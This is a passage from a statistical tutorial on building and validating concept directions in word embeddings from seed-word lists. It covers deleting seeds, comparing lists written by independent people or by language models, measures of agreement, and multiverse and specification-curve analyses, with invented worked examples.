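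The coefficient measures how well seed words can be told from unrelated words. This is a fairly easy task, so a list that really measures pleasantness could score well under the label "kindness". The analyst can make the task harder by taking the outside words from neighbouring concepts. The software's significance test treats the runs as independent observations, although they all reuse the same list. Raising the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 would therefore make the t statistic about ten times larger without adding any seed words.

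### Deleting awkward seeds

Once the analyst has found that delicate–dense doesn't fit, the tempting next step is to delete it. The list's PairDir would rise from 0.169 to 0.226, and the forecast agreement with a similar list from 0.62 to 0.67. But some such improvement is guaranteed. Without pair $i$, the list's score is

$$\bar r_{-i}=\frac{n\bar r-2r_i}{n-2},$$

which is higher than $\bar r$ whenever $r_i$ is below $\bar r$. Unless all the pairs score the same, at least one pair is below average, so an analyst can go on deleting and improving the score until only two pairs are left. A rise in coherence after a deletion is therefore no evidence that the deletion was right.

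Repeated deletion also narrows the concept. An analyst who kept only the three highest-scoring pairs in the soft–hard list would have soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest, which give a direction for a single adjective. A kindness list might have three pairs about moral concern, each with the difference vector (3, 1) from the earlier two-dimensional example, and one pair about manner, with the vector (1, 3). The pair about manner has the lowest PairDir score, 0.6 against 0.87 for the others. Deleting it raises the list's score from 0.8 to 1 and the association score of "strict" from 0.43 to 0.61. The deleted pair scored lowest because it represented a minority reading of kindness, not because it was faulty, and a measure of agreement will always give such pairs lower scores.

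Deleting seeds because of their influence on the result biases it more directly. Suppose eight pair scores scatter normally around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.08. Deleting the lowest raises the mean by 0.016 on average, more than half its standard error of 0.028. The interval for the remaining seven pairs is also too narrow, because the deletion removes part of the spread it should reflect. In the eight-pair example, an analyst who dropped the pair at −0.13 and reported only 0.045 to 0.106 would make a doubtful result look firm.

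Screening pairs by PairDir before scoring any target word is safer, but it still tends to remove disagreement from the results, because a pair whose difference points away from the others will often give target words unusual scores too.

Searching for a replacement word adds to these problems. Boutyline and Johnston tried roughly 100,000 words in place of "delicate", and the best of them will score well partly by chance. PairDir also scores whole pairs, so the analyst can't use it to determine whether "delicate" or "dense" is the word at fault. Replacing "dense" with "robust" would be just as reasonable and would lead to a different list.

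Another flaw in the tutorial's version of the search is that it keeps delicate–dense in the list when it adds each candidate as a ninth pair, so every candidate pair shares the word "dense" with an existing pair. A cosine of about 0.5 with delicate–dense, averaged over the eight existing pairs, would give a score of 0.06 even if the candidate had nothing to do with softness. The ten best candidates, which included "lopper" and "telephoto", scored between 0.037 and 0.057. An analyst who follows this code should remove delicate–dense before running the search.

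*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* keeps all the seed words, including doubtful ones, and combines them with human ratings, in the hope that each will reduce the noise in the other. The analyst doesn't have to decide which seed is wrong, but needs ratings for the concept and can't use the same ratings again to check the result.

### When removal is justified

An analyst has good reason to remove a seed that breaks an admission rule written before the results were known. A low PairDir score or a large influence score is a reason to check whether a pair breaks a rule, but isn't a fault in itself.

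The person who makes this check should get all the pairs, in random order and without scores, so that they don't look for faults only in unwelcome seeds. If the question is how well a word fits the concept, several people can rate every word independently, with a cut-off fixed in advance.

The report then gives the result with and without the removed seed. Suppose the pair at −0.13 is tender–tough, and the checker rejects it because "tender" can also mean a bid for a contract. If the ambiguity rule was in the dated file, the main result is 0.076 (0.045 to 0.106) from the shorter list, with the original list's 0.050 (−0.016 to 0.116) beside it. If someone wrote the rule after seeing the scores, the main result comes from the original list, and the shorter list is a sensitivity check. In both cases the report should give the pair's influence score alongside the date and reason for the change.

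When the analyst replaces a seed, the report also states how many candidates they tried and how they chose among them. A fair test of the new list relies on information not used in the search, such as human ratings of words outside the list or seed pairs written by someone else.

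## Comparing independently written seed lists

When 43 people wrote keyword lists from the same instructions, their lists differed enough to support opposite conclusions. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) described to them a set of 10,000 Twitter posts that contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, and asked for keywords that would select the posts about Obamacare and exclude the rest. Most participants were political science undergraduates at a selective college, and all could look at a sample of the posts.

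The median list had eight words. The 43 people named 149 different words, and 66% of those, about 98, appeared on only one list. Each person therefore contributed an average of 2.3 words that nobody else named, and a 44th person would probably have added about two new words.

In a second task, participants listed keywords about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. King and colleagues retrieved the posts that matched each list and scored every post by adding one for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. Average sentiment in the month after the attack ranged from clearly negative to fairly positive, depending on whose list they used.

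People chose these keywords to select documents, not to build directions. A keyword retrieves the posts that contain it, so a person who listed "horror" or "hero" may have partly determined the sentiment of the posts retrieved. A seed word is only one of several vectors in an average, and the analyst scores the same target words with every list, so the spread across 43 seed lists could be much smaller. But the experiment gives good reason to expect that people with the same instructions will think of different words.

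### Collecting the lists

Because the authors of published lists, such as the "female" sets, often borrow from one another, the analyst needs new lists, and can collect them like this:

1. Write one definition of the concept that covers both poles, and attach the admission rules.
2. Recruit authors who have seen neither each other's lists nor any results, preferably from different research groups.
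3. Ask each author for ten seed pairs in order of preference, and keep the first eight that pass the rules.
4. Apply the same casing, spacing and token rules to every list.
5. Build a direction from every list with the same formula, and report them all.

The lists need a fixed length because directions from longer lists agree better even when the authors' ideas don't. They also need a common rule for casing, because two authors who chose the same words could seem to disagree if only one capitalised them. Zhang and colleagues compared each of their ten gender pairs with its capitalised form, checking whether the two gave the same sign to each of 320 professions. With a cosine score, kappa was 0.65 for she–he and She–He but only 0.03 for gal–guy and Gal–Guy.

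The definition should not include example words, because many authors would copy them. Examples can also make it harder to think of other words. King and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which seeing one word from a set helped people recall the rest, while seeing more than a few strongly inhibited recall.

A detailed definition makes the lists more alike, so the results show only how much authors differ after reading it. To measure the definition's effect, the analyst can give half of the authors only the word "kindness" and see how much more their lists differ from one another.

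People can write different seed lists for the same concept. In the keyword experiment, almost all the words were recognisably relevant once named, though most people had failed to recall them. The analyst can therefore merge the lists and ask every author to accept or reject each word without knowing who proposed it. If the authors accept each other's words, their lists differ mostly because different words came to mind, but if one author rejects most of another's words, they probably disagree about the concept. The words that everyone accepts also make a good admissible pool for later resampling.

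Three authors are too few to estimate the spread between authors. If their results are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6 times the observed value. With ten authors, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

### Lists written by language models

Language models make it easy to produce seed lists, and researchers already use them to help choose words. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o filter the candidate words for their steering directions. But ten model-written lists are as informative as lists from ten different people only if the models choose words independently.

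*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing ranked lists of words that language models overuse. Rerunning the analysis with a different random seed produced lists with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation between GPT-4.1 mini and nano was also 0.96, so these two models differed no more than reruns of one model. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT and Anthropic's Haiku, and 0.46 between GPT and Google's Gemini.

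Writing seed words is a different task, so the analyst should directly measure how similar the models' seed lists are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has a suitable design. It collects 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compares similarity within a model with similarity between models. If seed lists from two models are as similar as two lists from one model, the two models should count as one author.

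Correlated lists add little information. If the results from $m$ lists have equal variances and an average correlation of $\rho$ in their errors, they are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent lists. Ten lists with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1.

Even a varied group of models may not represent human authors well. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares the words that people and models used to complete 846 analogies by averaging the word vectors of the answers to each analogy. The averages from two random halves of the human answers had a mean cosine of 0.898, while the closest model had a mean cosine of 0.825 with the human average. Splitting the human sample makes each half's average noisier, so the real gap is probably larger.

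A model asked to write a seed list may reproduce standard published lists from its training data. If the model under study writes the list, the list and the embedding table come from the same training. Agreement between them might partly reflect that shared training, though nobody seems to have tested this. A report should therefore label lists written by models and give their results separately from those for lists written by people.

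### Five measures of agreement

Two lists can agree in some respects and disagree in others, so the analyst needs several measures.

| Measure | Definition for lists A and B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Seed pairs in both lists, divided by all distinct pairs in either | Similarity between different words |
| Cosine between directions | $\cos(d_A,d_B)$ | Which target words the study is about |
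| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the target words' scores | A shift in all the scores |
| Agreement on sign | Share of target words with the same sign, or kappa | Order and distance from zero |
| Agreement on the conclusion | Whether both lists support a claim stated in advance | Everything that doesn't affect the claim |

Two lists of eight pairs with two pairs in common have a word overlap of 2/14, or 0.14. The directions may still be similar despite this low overlap if the other words are near-synonyms. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many pairs the writers were choosing from, by the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from recaptures. For two lists of $n$ pairs with $k$ in common, the estimate is $n^2/k$, or 32 here. It will be too low if some pairs, such as kind–cruel, occur to nearly everyone.

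*TOPol* (2025) grouped 543 directions in a language model's activations twice, once by their associated vocabulary and once by the cosine between them. The two groupings agreed no better than chance (adjusted Rand index 0.005, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). These directions did not come from seed words, so the result is only a warning against using word overlap as a substitute for the cosine.

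The measures based on target words can also conflict, as these invented scores on a kindness direction show:

| Target word | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| teacher | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| priest | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| judge | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| guard | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| soldier | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

Lists A and B put the words in the same order, but every score is 0.25 lower with list B, which changes the signs of "teacher" and "priest". Subtracting the vocabulary mean from the target vectors would remove one possible cause of such a shift. Lists A and C give matching signs for every word, but their rank correlation is only 0.54.

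All three lists support the claim that the first three occupations are kinder, on average, than the last three. List C contradicts the claim that "nurse" is kinder than "priest", and list B contradicts the claim that "priest" falls on the kind side. The analyst should therefore state the claim before building any direction and report how many of the lists support it. The other measures help explain any disagreement. For a claim about order, the rank correlation is more relevant than agreement on sign.

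### How much agreement to expect

A cosine of 0.6 between the directions derived from two authors' seed lists could mean that the authors disagree about the concept, or only that their lists are short. Comparing it with the cosine expected when two authors share the same idea of the concept helps to separate these explanations.

Suppose both authors draw $n$ different seed pairs from the same pool, with no pair in both lists. Scale each pair's difference vector to length one, as in formula (3), and let $r$ be the average cosine between two different pairs in the pool. Each direction is the average of $n$ such vectors. The dot product of the two directions is an average of cosines between one author's pairs and the other's, so its expected value is $r$. The squared length of one direction averages $n^2$ cosines, of which $n$ compare a pair with itself and equal one:

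$$\operatorname{E}\|d_A\|^2=\frac{n+n(n-1)r}{n^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Dividing the dot product by this squared length gives the approximate expected cosine:

$$c=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This formula gave 0.62 for the eight soft–hard pairs, with their PairDir of 0.17 as the estimate of $r$. Under formula (2), the result holds approximately if the difference vectors have similar lengths.

| Pairs per list | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.17$ | $r=0.5$ |
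|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

With a cosine of 0.62 between the directions derived from the two lists, the projections of about 29% of randomly oriented target words would change sign from one list to the other, even though both lists were meant to capture the same concept.

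Now suppose the observed cosine is 0.40 when the analyst expected 0.62. The average cosine *between* the authors' pairs must then be lower than the average *within* each list. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the averages within the lists, $r_{AB}$ is the average between them, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the expected cosines calculated from each list's own length and average, then

$$\cos(d_A,d_B)\approx\sqrt{c_Ac_B}\;\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_Ar_B}}$$

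The last factor estimates what the cosine would be if both lists were endless. It equals one if the authors share the same idea of the concept. Here it is 0.40/0.62 = 0.64, which suggests that they mean partly different things. By contrast, the two kindness directions in the earlier two-dimensional example had a cosine of 0.6, which would be unremarkable for lists of eight pairs with $r=0.17$. If the pairs within each list were nearly parallel, with $r=0.9$, the expected cosine would be 0.99, and 0.6 would be strong evidence that the lists describe two concepts.

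Chance can also lower the observed cosine, especially with short lists. To check this, the analyst can merge the two lists of eight pairs, divide the 16 pairs into two groups of eight in all 6,435 possible ways, and compute the cosine each time. If the real division gives a lower cosine than 95% of these, the two lists probably differ systematically. They may differ in something other than the concept, for example because one author prefers rarer words, so someone still has to read them.

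Pairs that appear in both lists raise the cosine. With two of eight pairs shared and $r=0.17$, the expected cosine is 0.72 instead of 0.62. The analyst can report the cosine with and without the shared pairs. In the check above, the analyst can keep the shared pairs in both groups and divide only the rest.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* gives an example of shared material inflating agreement. It compares sentiment directions from Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from the same messages translated into English and back. It calculates a reference value like $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$ from the agreement between halves of each set. All 15 observed cosines exceeded this reference, which assumes the two sets have independent errors. The cosine between directions from two authors' seed lists could exceed its expected value for the same reason if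 both authors copied from the same published list.

### Single pairs and long lists

If we replace the cosines in the formula for $c$ with correlations between scores, we get Cronbach's alpha. We can therefore use alpha to measure how much of the disagreement between individual gender pairs disappears when Du and colleagues average 23 of them.

The difference vectors of Zhang and colleagues' ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5. Two directions with that cosine would give the same sign to two thirds of randomly oriented target words, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. The observed kappas of 0.29 to 0.45 are about what the geometry predicts. Pairs with more similar difference vectors gave the same sign more often. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same sign with all ten pairs, and replacing man–woman with king–queen changed the sign of 28% of the professions.

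If the scores are roughly normal and centred on zero, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.65 between the scores from two single pairs. Putting this into the formula shows what averaging does:

| Pairs per list | Correlation between two lists' scores | Target words with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 23 | 0.98 | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues' single-pair results are thus compatible with an alpha of 0.98 for 23 similar pairs, well above the 0.7 that Du and colleagues considered acceptable. An alpha of 0.7 is a weak guarantee, because two lists with a correlation of 0.7 would, under the same assumptions, give opposite signs to about a quarter of the target words.

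Longer lists also bring the scores closer to human judgement, but the gains shrink. *The Geometry of Culture* tests this with 42 seed pairs for affluence, collected from five thesauri. In a survey, 398 Americans rated 59 words, such as "steak" and "golf", on a scale from working class to upper class. For each list length, the study drew 400 random combinations of pairs and correlated the resulting association scores with the ratings. The correlation averaged about 0.2 for single pairs and rose as the lists grew, but lists of ten pairs did not give substantially different results from lists of 40.

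The same algebra roughly reproduces this pattern. If every two pairs' scores have a correlation of $r$, the expected correlation between an $n$-pair list and the survey is

$$\rho_n=\rho_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

With $\rho_1=0.2$ and the reported correlation of 0.53 for the affluence direction, $r$ is about 0.12 for 42 pairs. The formula then gives a correlation with the survey of 0.44 for ten pairs and 0.49 for 20, with a limit of 0.57 however many pairs are added. The expected correlation between two separate lists would rise from 0.58 with ten pairs to 0.85 with 42, and eventually to one. Long lists would therefore correlate almost perfectly with each other but much less with the survey. Noise in the survey may account for some of that gap.

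These lists were all drawn from one research team's 42 pairs, so the figures don't show how many pairs would be enough for different teams to agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

Low agreement between seed lists limits their accuracy. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, if the scores from two comparable lists correlate at $c$, neither set of scores can be expected to correlate above $\sqrt c$ with any outside standard. With $c=0.62$, that limit is 0.79. High agreement raises the limit but doesn't make the scores accurate, because the lists may share an error. Du and colleagues explicitly leave validity to other studies.

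In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tested directions built from seed words against human ratings of animals, clothes, cities and other things. They used the ratings and word vectors of Grand and colleagues, and measured how often a direction put two words in the same order as the raters did. Random scores matched the raters' order 49% of the time.

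| Words and property | Accuracy of the seed-built direction |
|---|---|
| Sports by speed | 0.46 |
| US states by cost | 0.46 |
| Cities by arousal | 0.47 |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.48 |
| Animals by danger | 0.70 |
| Professions by gender | 0.85 |
| First names by gender | 0.87 |

The average across all the properties was 0.64, not far above the 0.58 from ranking words by frequency. The direction for size put "ant" between "crow" and "whale". It also greatly overestimated the size of a mammoth. Erk and Apidianaki suggest this may be because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning huge. If so, a direction built from another author's seed list for size would probably have the same error, because the ambiguity is in the target word. Erk and Apidianaki tested only one seed list per property, so their results don't show how well other lists would have agreed on the properties where the directions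 failed.

Their best method, which combines seed words with human ratings, raised the average from 0.64 to 0.80. The accuracy measure favours the fitted method, so this improvement is weaker evidence than it appears that the word vectors contain the right information and the seed words fail to extract it. With 50 words and five-fold cross-validation, 90% of the comparisons are between a test word and a training word whose rating the method has already used. A method that fitted the training ratings perfectly and put every test word in the middle would get 75% of those comparisons right without using any information about the test words. The low scores for the seed-built directions don't have this problem, because those directions use no ratings.

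Zhang and colleagues found similar failures with gender. They took traits that a 1974 questionnaire classed as desirable for women or for men, such as "compassionate" and "assertive", and checked whether each gender pair put them on the expected side. With the cosine score, kappa was 0.45 for mother–father, but 0.07 for woman–man and −0.08 for girl–boy, so a researcher who chose either of the last two pairs would have done no better than chance. This test is less direct than one using current ratings, because stereotypes from the 1970s may not match those in modern news text. But the pairs also did only moderately well on animal names with an explicit gender, such as "hen" and "rooster", with an average kappa of 0.42.

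A direction can be highly reproducible because it represents something other than the intended concept. In one of the Yoruba analyses in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, sentiment directions from separate halves of the messages had an average cosine of 0.943, but the sentiment direction at the same layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Word frequency could cause the same problem for seed lists. If every author picks common words for the kind pole and rarer ones for the cruel pole, their directions may agree because they all partly measure frequency. The analyst can check for this by building a direction from common and rare words unrelated to kindness and reporting its cosine with each author's direction.

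Human ratings of the target words give a more general check. The analyst collects them from people who didn't write any of the lists and correlates them with each list's scores separately. If the lists agree closely with each other but poorly with reliable ratings, adding lists by more authors won't solve the problem. The ratings suit a claim about what people associate with kindness. If the claim is about the model's associations, a mismatch could also mean that these differ from people's, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as the model's output when prompted with questions about the target words.

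## Multiverse analysis of measured associations

Comparing several authors' lists under one formula shows how far the authors disagree, but the formula is also a choice. Two analysts with the same list can get different scores if one scales the word vectors first or uses only four of the eight pairs. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. Each complete combination, including the seed list, is called a specification.

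Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, introduced the method by reanalysing a psychology study. The study had found that fertility was associated with lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women in relationships (p = 0.012 in the first of two samples). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. Steegen and colleagues identified five such choices and took the alternatives, where possible, from the original researchers' other papers. They dropped 60 of the 180 combinations as inconsistent and ran the remaining 120 on the first sample, where only seven gave a significant result.

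A specification curve displays such results by plotting every estimate from lowest to highest, with marks beneath each one showing which options produced it. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed it in a working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), and published it as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). In the working paper, they used it to test a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Their 1,728 specifications gave estimates from one fewer death to 12 more. Although 1,704 of the estimates were positive, only 37 were statistically significant. The marks showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options.

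### A grid of 120 specifications

Suppose five authors have written seed lists for kindness from the same definition, and an analyst wants to know whether "strict" falls on the kind side. The analyst starts by listing the choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Seed list | Author A, B, C, D or E |
| List size | The author's first four, six or eight pairs |
| Partners | Keep the pairs, or pool the words at each pole |
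| Scaling of differences | Scale each pair's difference to length one, or leave it |
| Normalisation | Scale every word vector to length one beforehand, or leave it |
| Centring | Subtract the vocabulary mean from every vector before anything else, or leave it |

These options give 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 combinations, but half of them have to go. Pooled words have no pair differences to scale, so 60 combinations are impossible. Another 60 keep the pairs without scaling the differences, which gives the same direction as pooling and would count each pooled result twice. What remains is formula (3) with pairs and formula (2) without them. The two choices about partners and scaling therefore merge into a single choice of pairing, and the grid has 120 specifications. (The next section considers whitening, another way to rescale the table.)

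The results also have to be on one scale. Cosines share a scale as long as every direction points from cruel to kind, but one specification may spread the vocabulary's cosines twice as widely as another. The analyst should therefore also record the target word's percentile among a fixed set of common words. The percentile shows whether "strict" is kinder than most words, which is a slightly different question, so it needs its own plot.

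Running the grid takes little compute, since it needs only 120 directions and one matrix multiplication. For much larger grids, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of a few thousand specifications.

In this invented example, the scores for "strict" range from −0.125 to 0.245, with a median of 0.07, and 83 of the 120 are positive. On the specification curve, the marks for list E would cluster at the left end, while the marks for the two pairing options would be scattered along the whole curve.

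### Which choice moves the result

In a complete grid, every option appears equally often with every other option, so the analyst can split the variance of the scores exactly. For a choice with $K$ options, let $m_k$ be the average score over all specifications that use option $k$, and $m$ the overall average. That choice accounts for

$$V=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k-m)^2$$

of the total. The averages for the five lists are 0.20, 0.12, 0.07, 0.01 and −0.10, and the overall average is 0.06. The seed list therefore accounts for 0.0103 of a total variance of 0.0128.

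| Choice | Share of variance | Average change in score when only this choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed list | 80.6% | 0.14 |
| Centring | 12.5% | 0.08 |
| Seed list and centring in combination | 5.3% | |
| Normalisation | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| List size | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| Pairing | 0.2% | 0.01 |

There is a third row because the effect of centring depends on the list. Centring raises the score by 0.14 with list D and leaves it unchanged with list E, because the constant it removes, $\mu\cdot d_L$, differs between the lists.

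The shares depend on which options are in the grid, and one unusual seed list would raise the share attributed to the choice of seed list. The average changes are easier to compare between studies, because adding options to one choice has less effect on the figures for the others.

Short lists would differ somewhat even if the authors shared one idea of kindness. If bootstrapping each list gives a standard error of about 0.03, the averages of lists drawn from a single pool would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The five averages here have a standard deviation of 0.113, so the lists probably differ systematically.

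This analysis treats each score as exact. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, represent each specification by a distribution instead, so that its uncertainty counts too. For two normal distributions with means $m$ and $m'$ and standard deviations $s$ and $s'$, one of their distances is

$$\sqrt{(m-m')^2+(s-s')^2}$$

Two lists that both give a score of 0.05, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.10, are 0.07 apart on this measure. With equal weights, the average squared distance from the centre of the multiverse is the variance of the scores plus the variance of the standard errors. An analyst can split the variance of the standard errors into the parts due to each choice, just as with the variance of the scores.

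### Equal weight for each list

Counting specifications can give some authors more weight than others. If only four of author E's pairs pass the admission rules, list E has eight specifications instead of 24, and 83 of the remaining 104 scores are positive. The positive share rises from 69% to 80%, although the authors disagree as much as before.

To prevent this, the analyst computes the result within each list first and then averages over the lists. The lists' shares of positive scores are 100%, 100%, 96%, 50% and 0%, which average 69% regardless of how many specifications list E has. A list has more specifications when more technical options suit it, which is no reason to trust its author more.

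### What mattered in a comparison with surveys

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) ran a large grid of this kind on older word vectors. They asked 247 people to rate 57 identities, such as "nurse" and "thug", on seventeen dimensions, including gender, age, race, goodness, and association with institutions such as medicine or the family. They also used three existing sets of ratings.

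They then scored the identities with 12 sets of pretrained vectors and several published formulas. The seed words came from the survey's own rating scales, from those scales extended with a thesaurus, or from earlier papers. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the scores and the average ratings, which was 0.32 over all conditions.

Accuracy depended most on the dimension. The vectors reflected associations with institutions best on average, and gender much better than race. Accuracy was higher on dimensions where the identities' average ratings varied more (the correlation between that variance and a dimension's effect on accuracy was 0.91). The choice of vectors could lower the correlation with measured associations by as much as 0.35, though nine of the 12 sets of vectors were the best for at least one dimension. The choice of formula made only a marginal difference.

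The choice of seed words also made little difference, except in one case for gender. Taking the seed words from the survey's own scale, which ran from "always male" to "always female", lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with a standard list that includes "he" and "she". An analyst who used only the survey's words would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because they look like an obvious choice.

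These results are less reassuring about seed words than they seem. The dimension isn't an analytic choice for someone who wants to measure kindness, and the set of vectors isn't one for someone studying a particular model. Nor do similar accuracies mean that two lists agree. If two lists' scores have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with a survey, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between

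$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If the scores from two seed lists each correlate at 0.32 with the same variable, the correlation between the two sets of scores can be anywhere from −0.80 to 1. The analyst therefore has to compare the scores directly to find out whether the lists agree.

Joseph and Morgan also checked individual identities, using the most accurate method for each dimension. The vectors matched the survey's ordering in about 75% of the comparisons tested, and in almost all of those involving identities at the extremes. A word near the middle of a dimension, as "strict" may be for kindness, is therefore harder to place correctly than an extreme word like "cruel".

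### Choices that are not equivalent

A multiverse can hide a real effect if it contains poor analyses. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median estimate over the resulting 1,216 specifications was 0.01. Half of the specifications controlled for fatigue, which biases the estimate because fatigue in the simulation is a result of both inflammation and depression. Many also relied on a single noisy blood marker. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the options they could justify, two multiverses of six specifications remained, one for each plausible view of what causes fatigue.

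They argue that options belong in one multiverse only if there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well, estimate the same effect and have similar precision. If one option is clearly better, the analyst should use it. If nobody knows which is better, the analyst should run the alternatives separately and treat the comparison as exploratory.

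By this standard, the 120-specification grid is too large. Longer lists are less noisy, so the versions with four and six pairs belong in a separate check. Centring isn't arbitrary either when the claim is about a sign, because the constant $\mu\cdot d_L$ can change it. Saraceno and Calcagnì likewise require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, some of the spread comes from changing the question. Replacing the two-pole direction with a one-pole direction would be such a change, especially where one pole is an unmarked norm, the concern *Whose Centre Holds?* raises about race.

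Keeping only eight-pair lists and centred vectors leaves 20 specifications. "Strict" scores as kind in all 16 that use lists A to D, and as unkind in all four that use list E. The disagreement is much clearer in this smaller grid, and the next step is to read list E. If its pairs describe manner, such as gentle–harsh, and the written definition excludes manner, the list breaks an admission rule and is removed. If the definition allows both readings, the report should give a result for each.

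Steegen and colleagues had a similar problem with the question about relationships. Its ambiguous answer could be coded in three ways, so a clearer question would have cut their multiverse from 120 specifications to 40. They call this "deflating" the multiverse and recommend doing it through better theory and measurement. For seed lists, that usually means defining the concept more precisely.

Deciding which analytic options are equivalent also takes judgement. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, note that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, expect uncertain cases to be common and warn that researchers might classify options according to whether they support the desired result. But they also describe a political science multiverse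 whose results varied widely until a critic clearly specified the quantity to be estimated. Much of the variation had come from models that were not justified for estimating that quantity.

### Specifications that overlap

Positive scores in 83 of 120 specifications do not imply a 69% chance that "strict" is kind, because the specifications are not equally likely to be right and share most of their inputs. All 24 scores from list A, for instance, use the author's first four pairs. Rohrer and colleagues call the mistake of reading such a share as a probability the "illusion of probability".

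The 120 signs come from only five lists, so they cannot be treated as independent. If they were independent coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 83 to 37 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Four of the five lists have positive averages, and five coin tosses give at least four matching results 38% of the time.

The same problem affects the standard error. Treating the 120 scores as independent gives an average of 0.06 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.08, but treating the five list averages as the data widens the interval to between −0.08 and 0.20. The second calculation is a simple version of the multilevel model that Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis leads to.

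Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and found that the specifications still tended to agree on the sign of the effect. The 1,704 positive estimates out of 1,728 in the unshuffled data were therefore weak evidence of a link (p = 0.156). They also reanalysed an experiment in which fictitious job applicants had either distinctively Black names or other names. Applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, but this agreement had a p-value of 0.125. The median difference of 3.1 percentage points was much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.002.

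### A joint test with random word lists

These p-values come from a joint test of the whole curve. The analyst creates many data sets in which the effect is absent, runs every specification on each, and compares the observed curve with the resulting curves. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to an R package, lists three ways to summarise a curve: the median estimate, the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction, and a combined z-value. The last two need a p-value for every specification. For association scores without p-values, the analyst can use the median and the share of scores with the majority sign.

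An embedding table has no column of hurricane names to shuffle. Shuffling target words between two groups, as WEAT does, would leave the seed words unchanged. To test the seed words, the analyst can replace them with random words:

1. For each distinct seed word, draw a random word of similar frequency, with the same part of speech and token form. Exclude the target words and all the original seed words.
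2. Put the random word wherever the seed word appeared, in every list and at every list size. This keeps the overlap between lists and the order of the pairs.
3. Run all 120 specifications and record the summary statistics.
4. Repeat with new random words, for example 1,000 times.

If $b$ of the $B$ random sets give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

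If the seed words for kindness are more common than those for cruelty, the frequency-matched random lists have the same imbalance, so their scores show how much of the result frequency alone could produce. The average of these scores may not be zero, so the analyst should measure how far the real result is from that average.

Whether a median of 0.07 is unusual depends on the table. Suppose random lists are independent and give "strict" scores that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The median of five such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.054, so it would be at least 0.07 from zero about 19% of the time. If the random scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead, the median's standard deviation would be about 0.016, and 0.07 would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

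The analyst can also compare each list with the random lists. With a standard deviation of 0.03, list A's average of 0.20 and list E's average of −0.10 are both far outside the range expected by chance. "Strict" would then have a real association with both directions, but with opposite signs, and a single joint p-value would not show this.

Rohrer and colleagues question whether the null hypothesis of a joint test is sensible and matches how researchers read the result. That concern applies here, since almost everyone already thinks a kindness list is better than random words. Random pairs also lack the shared component that any themed list has. A harder test uses lists for neighbouring concepts, such as pleasantness, matched on frequency in the same way. If "strict" scores similarly with those lists, the result isn't specific to kindness.

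### Choosing the set to suit the result

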